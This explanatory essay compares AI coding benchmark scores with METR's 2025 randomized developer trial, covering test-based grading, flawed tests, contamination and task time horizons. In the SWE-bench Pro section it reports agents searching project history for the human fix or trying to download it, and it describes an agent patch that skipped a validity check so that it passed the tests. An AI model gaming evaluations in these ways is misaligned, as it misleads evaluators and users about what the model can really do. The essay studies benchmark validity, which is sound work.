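# Why AI coding benchmarks and METR's 2025 developer trial seemed to disagree

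## The puzzle and the measurements behind it

In the first half of 2025, two measures of AI's programming ability seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic advertised in *The best AI for developers* that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made of real software problems. Over the same months METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who mostly worked with that model or its predecessor when they used AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that these programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they could not.

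The two results seem to conflict. If a model can fix seven out of ten software problems by itself, a skilled programmer should finish sooner with its help, or at least no later, since METR let its programmers ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help. Part of the explanation is that the two numbers measure different things, which is easier to see by following one small programming task from start to finish.

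### One bug, from report to merged fix

Pandas is a free library for the programming language Python, used to analyse tables of data. It is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. The code sits in a repository, a shared store that also keeps the history of every change. The project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Becker and colleagues explain these terms with a pandas bug from March 2025, which is a good example partly because of what happened after the fix.

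The bug concerned correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of figures move together. For some tables, pandas returned impossible values, well above 1. Somebody reported this in an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs to fix and features to build. Rounding caused the bug, because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. When the figures in a column are almost identical (the developers discussed 1.35951 and 1.3595100000000007), the calculation divides by a number very close to zero, which turns a tiny error into a large one.

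A contributor with the username j-hendricks (2025) submitted a fix titled *BUG: Clip corr edge cases between -1.0 and 1.0* as a pull request, which is a proposed code change put forward for review. The fix simply set any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The contributor also added a test, a short piece of code that runs the correlation function and fails if the result is outside the range. A mature project has many such tests, together called its test suite, and developers rerun the suite on each change to check that it hasn't broken something else. This pull request passed all 42 of the project's automatic checks.

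The change still had to pass code review, in which another developer reads it and asks for corrections. The maintainer, mroeschke, first asked whether a related function for a different kind of correlation needed the same repair. j-hendricks answered that it did not, because that function ranks the data first and so avoids the near-zero division. mroeschke then asked for an entry in the release notes and, after seeing it, asked for a shorter one under another heading. The requests about the notes did not affect what the code computed. mroeschke merged the pull request into pandas on 25 March, five days after it was submitted.

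The fix broke another basic statistic. The same code also computes covariance, which is related to correlation but has no upper limit, and the fix cut covariances down to 1 whenever the table had gaps. Tom Augspurger, a developer who also works on Dask, a library that builds on pandas, noticed the odd results. In his four-row example, a covariance of 13 came out as 1. The original contributor, j-hendricks, opened a new issue for the mistake. The change had passed 42 checks and a maintainer's review because none of the checks covered this case and the reviewer did not think of it either.

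### Two ways to grade the same code

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from work much like the pandas repair. The AI system receives the problem and writes a change, then the benchmark's software runs tests written by the human author of the original pull request. METR's *Research Update* (2025) calls this method algorithmic scoring, meaning that an automatic rule grades the code, usually by whether it passes a set of tests. The method is practical because the tests run quickly, researchers can reuse them on every new model, and nobody has to read the code.

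In holistic scoring, a person rather than a rule judges whether a change meets all the project's requirements. The usual standard is whether the change is mergeable, meaning good enough for the maintainers to accept. When METR graded code this way, a change had to be sound on every count. Reviewers looked first at whether the core function worked and whether the change came with adequate tests of its own. They also checked the documentation and formatting, and looked for code that was wordy, brittle or hard to maintain.

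The pandas bug shows how algorithmic and holistic scoring can disagree. Suppose an AI system had written the same correction to the correlation function but no new test and no release note. It would get full marks under algorithmic scoring based on the correlation test, but mroeschke would have sent it back. Holistic scoring is closer to what maintainers want, but it doesn't guarantee correct code, since the reviewer missed the covariance error, as did the tests. It also takes an expert's time on every attempt.

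The way AI models are trained could also make an algorithmic score overstate how useful they are. AI developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, rewarding the model when its answer passes. METR points out that this could make models better at work that a test can grade than at work that it cannot, such as writing clear documentation.

### Capability and uplift

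Even a benchmark with perfect grading would leave a further gap, because it measures an AI system working alone. In SWE-bench Verified, that system is normally an agent, an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can read files, edit code and run commands by itself. When Anthropic ran an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark, it reported that the model edited a file by naming a passage and its replacement. The tool made the change only if the passage occurred exactly once. Otherwise, it returned an error message and the model tried again. The final score measures the system's capability by how often this process ends in code that passes.

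Uplift is the change in what people achieve, or how fast they achieve it, when they have AI. METR's trial measured it as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, the result is +19 percent, so a positive number means people were slower with AI.

This is hard to measure fairly because programmers who like AI may differ from those who avoid it, and programmers who have a choice tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it. A randomized trial avoids these problems by assigning people or tasks to the treatment by chance. In METR's trial, the programmers listed real issues from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they made the list first, having AI could not lead them to split one job into three and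 so inflate the results.

A trial can also randomize people instead of tasks, and it can compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did both. Participants were randomly given one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own work to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The pilot measured the uplift of one model over the other, so it doesn't directly show how either compares with working without AI.

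A benchmark tests whether AI alone can produce something that passes a check, while a trial measures whether people with AI finish sooner than similar people without it. The two results can be far apart. In an invented example, an agent's code passes the tests 70 percent of the time. The programmer spends 25 minutes instructing the agent, waiting and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the code fails.

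| Situation | Minutes without AI | Average minutes with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes needs no further work | 60 | 43 | −28% |
| Code that passes needs 30 minutes of finishing | 60 | 64 | +7% |
| The same finishing work, but a programmer who is new to the project | 120 | 82 | −32% |

The agent's benchmark score is 70 percent in all three rows, but its effect on working time changes. Half an hour of writing tests and documentation is enough to turn a sizable speedup into a small slowdown. With a less experienced programmer, the result is a speedup again, because that person had more time to save. An AI system that never completes a whole task could also score zero and still save time by finding the right file or finishing a line of code.

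Nobody could therefore have told from the benchmark score whether AI would speed up or slow down the developers in the trial. None of this proves that finishing work or experience caused the 19 percent slowdown.

### The tools of early 2025

The programmers in METR's trial could use any AI tools they liked, and most of them worked in Cursor, a program for reading and writing code that is a modified version of the editor Visual Studio Code. Cursor offered AI in two main forms, autocomplete and a chat panel. Autocomplete suggested code as the programmer typed. For example, if the programmer typed the first line of a function called "add_two_numbers", it would suggest the line that does the adding. In the chat panel, the programmer typed a request and a model searched the project, ran commands and edited files. Cursor then highlighted the edits for the programmer to accept or reject.

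The model behind the panel was usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could either answer immediately or reason at length first. Anthropic released it together with Claude Code, an agent that carries out whole tasks from the command line. The company reported that in early testing, Claude Code completed some tasks in a single pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. But Claude Code was only a limited preview at the time, and developers in the trial still typically worked in an editor and read what the model proposed.

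Agents have improved a lot since then. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at a roughly even chance of success on software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, compared with about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the newest models were difficult to measure at all. Their judgment has improved less. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that month, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

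### Why the conflict matters

Trials cost much more to run than benchmarks. METR's programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, at $150 an hour, so their pay alone came to about $74,000. The work ran from February to June, and better models came out during that time. People who want to predict AI's effect on software jobs or a company's costs therefore have a reason to extrapolate from benchmark scores instead. But in March 2025, while the trial was still running, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was still unclear.

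METR told the programmers it recruited that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, since faster research yields better AI, which could speed up research again. If benchmark scores overstate uplift, a forecaster who relies on them will expect this feedback loop too early. Expecting it too late could leave people unprepared.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question inside a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length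 of task that AI can handle according to benchmark trends with the length in companies' internal data. The benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios should probably not be taken at face value, because the companies' tasks differ from the benchmark's and some of the gap may come from how each side counts, but even a small fraction of such a gap would matter a great deal to a forecast.

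A forecast about the economy can also go wrong by assuming that firms' software output rises as much as their coding productivity. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive without a matching rise in the software the firms produced. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

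## SWE-bench Verified and what a passing score shows

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which grades code with tests that the model can't see. Programmers wrote those tests only to check their own fixes. This makes the tasks realistic, but the tests sometimes pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

### How a task is built and graded

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built 2,294 tasks from pull requests that 12 popular Python projects had merged. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the researchers kept only pull requests that addressed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests to confirm that they failed on the code before the fix and passed on the code after it.

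The AI system starts from the project as it stood before the fix and submits a patch, a set of changes to the files. The benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the patch solved the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, as evidence that the patch did not break something else. The system gets credit for the task only if every test in both groups passes.

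The human fix is public, so whoever runs the benchmark has to stop the model from looking it up. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how Epoch deletes any project history from after the issue and cuts off network access. Epoch also tells the model not to change the tests. Renaming a function might improve the code, but the hidden tests would still call the function by its old name and fail.

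*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had found that creating the point (1, 2) could crash with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither 1 nor 2 is imaginary. This happened only when SymPy's automatic simplification was switched off. SymPy checks a coordinate by taking its imaginary part and raises an error if the result is not zero. With simplification off, it left the imaginary part of 1 as an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as non-zero.

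The human fix changed the check to reject a point only when SymPy can establish that the imaginary part is not zero. An AI agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever simplification was off. Its patch stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests, so the benchmark counted the task as solved. But skipping the check also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates, which the human fix correctly rejects. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point.

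### From 2 percent to 95 percent

In the first evaluation, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved only 1.96 percent of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests checked details that the issue never mentioned. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a subset that people had checked for such faults. According to Epoch, 93 software developers took part, with three of them independently reviewing each task. The 500 remaining tasks make up SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the version that AI companies quoted.

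The two models that programmers used most in METR's trial did well on SWE-bench Verified by the standards of the time. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of technical notes on the models, gives a score of 49.0 percent for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The newsletter Towards AI reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3 percent in its ordinary mode, and 70.3 percent when run with additional software on a subset of the tasks. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 48.9 percent.

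The subset accounts for only 1.4 of the 8 points between 62.3 and 70.3 percent. Anthropic ran the model on 489 of the 500 tasks, and the technical notes give 63.7 percent for the ordinary mode on those 489. Both ordinary-mode scores fit the same result of about 311 solved tasks, which is 62.3 percent of 500 and 63.7 percent of 489. The other 6.6 points came from extra computation, which the system used to make several attempts in parallel and rank them to choose one. A programmer who typed a request into Cursor would normally have got one attempt, so the figure to compare with METR's trial is about 62 percent rather than 70.

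Scores have since risen close to 100 percent. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the companies' own documents, which listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5 percent.

### Wrong code that passes

Other passing patches have had the same problem as CodeStory's SymPy patch. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu took the passing patches of three leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's tests on them. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. The score of one agent, OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 53.0 to 49.2 percent.

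They then looked for mistakes that the projects' own tests would miss. Their program, PatchDiff, gives a language model the human fix and the AI's patch and prompts it to write a new test that one passes and the other fails. This produced such a test for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. Two correct programs may handle a meaningless input differently, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. Half of the 22 had fixed the reported bug but broken something else, much as the pandas fix for correlation broke covariance.

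Wang and colleagues estimated from this sample that 11 percent of passing patches are wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6 points too high. The true share of wrong patches could be much larger, because they couldn't reach a verdict on two thirds of the sample.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with a similar method in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran these on both the human fix and the AI patches, and checked any disagreement by hand. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values. The project's test used data with missing values in both the x and y columns. A patch from IBM's agent removed the missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns no longer had the same length. The patch passed the test but would have failed on data with missing values in only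 one column.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak in this way. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had produced for those tasks, 92 were wrong. The grading software also had a bug that made it misread the names of some tests in the logs. Together, the weak tests and the bug had let through 169 wrong patches from agents on the leaderboard. Correcting for both lowered the top agent's score from 55.0 to 53.6 percent. This correction is much smaller than Wang and colleagues', partly because Wang and colleagues ran every test in each project, which alone removed 4.5 points. Another reason is that Yu and colleagues could only write tests for tasks that at least one agent had already passed.

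If the larger estimate also held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score would fall from 62 percent to about 56. The model would still fix more than half of the bugs without help, so weak tests can't be the main reason the benchmark and the trial seemed to disagree. But both studies tested only whether the code behaved correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied a stricter standard by asking maintainers whether they would accept the code.

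### Correct code that fails

Tests can also be too strict. A hidden test may require a function name or error message that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. The 93 developers were supposed to remove such tasks, but they missed some. Epoch estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks contain errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's estimate is higher. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected working code. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The rate among the remaining tasks is probably much lower, because OpenAI audited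 the ones where it expected problems.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed roughly 190 tasks, but overly strict tests may have caused some of those failures. Weak tests may also have let some incorrect fixes pass, so its true rate of correct fixes could be higher or lower than 62 percent.

The audit also makes the latest scores look odd. A model that scores 95.5 percent fails only about 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass around 60 of those whose tests, according to OpenAI, reject working code. This is possible because a test that rejects some correct solutions will still accept one that matches the original. Better models may be better at guessing the names a project's developers would have chosen. But they could also match the original because they have seen it, which was OpenAI's other reason for giving up on the benchmark.

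### Tasks the models may have seen

AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code, and the 12 projects in SWE-bench are public. The training data can therefore include the issues and the human fixes, which researchers call contamination.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for memorization by giving models the name of the project and the text of the issue, but none of the code, and asking which file needed changing. This should be very hard without prior knowledge of the project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a correct file for 68 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 46 percent of more recent issues from the same 12 projects and 53 percent of issues from seven other popular projects, including pandas. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

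Some issues mention the file, which gives away the answer. When the researchers removed those issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 35 percent on the recent issues and 40 percent on the other projects, so the gap remained. In another test, they showed the model the lines just before a passage that the human fix had changed and asked it to continue. It reproduced at least one changed passage exactly for 12.3 percent of the tasks. A short passage might match by luck, but Claude 4 Opus did this for 31.6 percent.

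This is good evidence that the models had memorized something about the benchmark. It doesn't show how much memorization raised their scores, because finding the right file is only the first step of a fix, and a capable agent with access to the code would often find it anyway.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect by disguising the tasks. They renamed files, functions and classes, so that a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, then checked that the program behaved the same way and still had the bug. A model that understood the code should do about as well as before. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, GPT 5.1's from 44.6 to 36.2 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8 to 66.8. A fourth model's score fell 14.4 points,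 but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

The new names caused most of the drop in performance, and most of the extra work was navigating the project. On one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, an agent took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

To test whether strange names make any code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.27 percent, which suggests that the names alone did not hurt it. But it solved only 19 tasks each time, too few to rule out a modest effect. The models tested are also newer than those in METR's trial, and the older models may have relied on memory more or less than these did.

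Agents also do badly on new tasks that nobody has disguised. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a collection of new issues, of which the best agent solved 19.25 percent. The same agents scored far higher on the original benchmark under identical settings. Some of that drop may be due to harder tasks. But within the new collection, the best agent did better on issues from the old SWE-bench projects (22.96 percent solved) than on those from other projects (18.89 percent), even though the other projects were smaller and simpler.

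These results mix two kinds of memory. Knowing a public project's layout and names helps with any task in that project, and the projects in METR's trial were open source, so the models may well have had the same advantage there. Remembering a particular fix was no use in the trial, because the programmers were working on issues that nobody had fixed yet. A benchmark score that depends on remembered fixes therefore overstates how much the models could help those programmers.

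### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, the new benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale published 731 of them, held back 858 and took the remaining 276 from private code. The public tasks cover four programming languages instead of Verified's one, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes, and they are meant to take longer.

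The private tasks address contamination, since a model is unlikely to have trained on code that was never public. Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 percent of the public tasks but 17.8 percent of the private ones. Pro also adds a list of requirements to each issue, which is meant to make grading fairer by showing the model what the hidden tests check.

Scores were low at first and rose quickly. The figures below come from the companies' own reports and from Scale.

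| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 62.3%, or 70.3% with extra computation | none |
| GPT-5 (2025) | over 70% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Small differences between such scores mean little, because the software around the model affects them too. CAIS, an AI safety organisation, ran GPT-5.4-mini in a plain command-line setup and got 38.3 percent. The same model got 50.7 percent with OpenAI's own agent software, and OpenAI had reported 54.4 percent. CAIS also caught agents searching the project's history for the human-written fix or trying to download it, and had to block both.

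Pro still grades with tests taken from old pull requests, and it inherited their faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* used Claude to audit 100 of the tasks and found that many of the tests barely checked what the issue required. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task could only be passed with wrong code. Its "is not one of" operator should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The original developers had written the operator backwards and later fixed it, but the benchmark used their tests from before the fix, so only code that returned false could pass.

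OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar verdict in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers thought 9.4 percent of all the tasks had tests that were too weak. Most of the other faults OpenAI described were unfair to the model: overly strict tests, or incomplete or misleading instructions.

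Pro may already be going out of use. Morph reported in *SWE-bench Pro* that, as of mid-September 2026, it could find no score on the benchmark for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, and in November Pigott (2026) presented one in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. It has 100 tasks from 87 projects, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. Its graders give partial credit and check for faults that would make a maintainer reject the code. For nearly half of the tasks, Pigott also tested the grader on lazy or deliberately deceptive patches and on alternative solutions, which should catch tests that are too weak or too strict. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7. Those scores are close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, but Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current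 models.

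## Task time horizons and whose time they count

A benchmark score is difficult to interpret unless you know how hard the tasks were. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, with length defined as the time people need to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* presented this measure partly as a way to explain why models that beat experts on many tests gave so little help in everyday work. The best models could do some tasks that take an expert hours, but they were reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes.

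Task length could explain part of the conflict between SWE-bench and METR's trial, where the average task took about two hours. But that depends on whose hours METR counts, because a project's maintainers can be many times faster than a skilled outsider.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR started with 170 tasks that software could grade. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, took people a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

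METR then timed people on the tasks. Its own staff did the shortest ones. For the rest, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. These professionals got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, could not use AI, and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If two people took 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained that some people take much longer than everyone else, and METR did not want them to dominate the estimate.

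The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the time a task takes doesn't always reflect its difficulty. People who know how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as people multiply 67 by 34 by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wanted to set expertise aside and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. A long horizon therefore means that a model can keep a long piece of work on track, not that it has rare knowledge.

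METR also ignored failed attempts, and about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. Leaving them out may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) said that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but that counting the failures would have lengthened the time estimates. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

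Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. For every model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 minutes is as big a step as going from 5 to 10 hours. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance. The formula is:

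chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any β.

### A two-hour task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was only about 15 minutes. These two points are enough to work out β. In a March note on its statistics, METR (2026) gives the 80 percent horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Since 15 minutes is about a quarter of 59, β must be close to 1, and the formula becomes very simple:

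odds of success = h ÷ t

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a two-hour task, the odds are 59 ÷ 120, or about one to two, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed about 33 percent of the time. That is compatible with its 62 percent score on SWE-bench Verified, which has few long tasks. The programmers who annotated the benchmark estimated that only three of its 500 tasks would take more than four hours.

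The formula is less trustworthy for tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's results with a different curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, so an agent succeeds at a task twice as long as its horizon 25 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under the formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an eight-hour task, Ord's curve predicts 0.4 percent and the formula predicts 11 percent. The model actually succeeded in 4 percent of its attempts at METR's seven eight-hour research tasks.

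The time horizon also depends on how attempts are scored. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. When it gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. METR thought this overstated the model's ability, because getting half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

### The trend and its error bars

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Growth may have been faster in more recent years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

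METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. If its tasks are unusually hard for AI, every model's measured horizon is too short, but the growth from one model to the next is much the same. Individual horizons are very uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

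METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too flat. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online. Almost all of the difference came from a few research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.

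The tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

For the models in METR's trial, the more relevant problem is with short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, so it doesn't show that the model was dependable on 10-minute jobs and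 undependable on 25-minute ones.

### Contractors and maintainers

The people METR timed were seeing each task for the first time, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. The distinction is small for self-contained tasks, which involve little project background, but it could matter a great deal for a bug in an existing codebase.

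METR tested this on five issues from one of its own repositories, all of them real work that its staff had needed to do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* has times for both maintainers and contractors on four pieces of that work:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor ÷ maintainer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
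| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If anything, the table understates the gap, because their solutions to issues 8 and 11 did not get full marks.

METR gave the same issues to agents running on GPT-4o, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. The clearest case is issue 11, which involved adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but the agents failed in all 30 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, it should have succeeded on about 85 percent of five-minute tasks and 24 percent of 93-minute tasks.

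Thirty failures in a row is a bad result even when task length is measured by how long contractors take, but thirty attempts at one issue are closer to one observation than to thirty, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it every time. For example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third.

The contractors often did not know the project's tools and had to ask what they were, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. Contractor time still seems to be a better predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

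Maintainers also needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade an agent's attempt. On a five-minute fix, checking one failed attempt uses up most of the time the AI could have saved.

### The two-hour task on both clocks

The developers in METR's trial worked on projects they knew well, so their times were more like a maintainer's than a contractor's. Suppose one of them needs two hours for a task. The 33 percent above was calculated on the assumption that a contractor would also need two hours. METR measured its horizons in contractor time, so the task would count as ten hours if the contractor took 5 times as long, and as 36 hours if the contractor took 18 times as long. In the last row of the table below, the contractor is instead assumed to need a fixed 80 extra minutes to get to know the code.

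| Contractor's time for a maintainer's two-hour task | Length on the contractor's clock | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 hours | 33% |
| 5 times as long | 10 hours | 9% |
| 18 times as long | 36 hours | 3% |
| 80 minutes longer | 3 hours 20 minutes | 23% |

A fixed delay is plausible because the extra time in METR's four comparisons is always between 64 and 93 minutes, even though the multiples range from 5.7 to 18.6. We would expect this pattern if the contractors spent most of the extra time learning their way around, which they would have to do only once however long the task was.

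METR's timings on SWE-bench Verified also support this. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors, who didn't have that preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the "less than 15 minutes" group. They took between two and three hours on each of two tasks estimated at one to four hours. Unfamiliarity with the code made a big difference on the short tasks but had no visible effect on the long ones.

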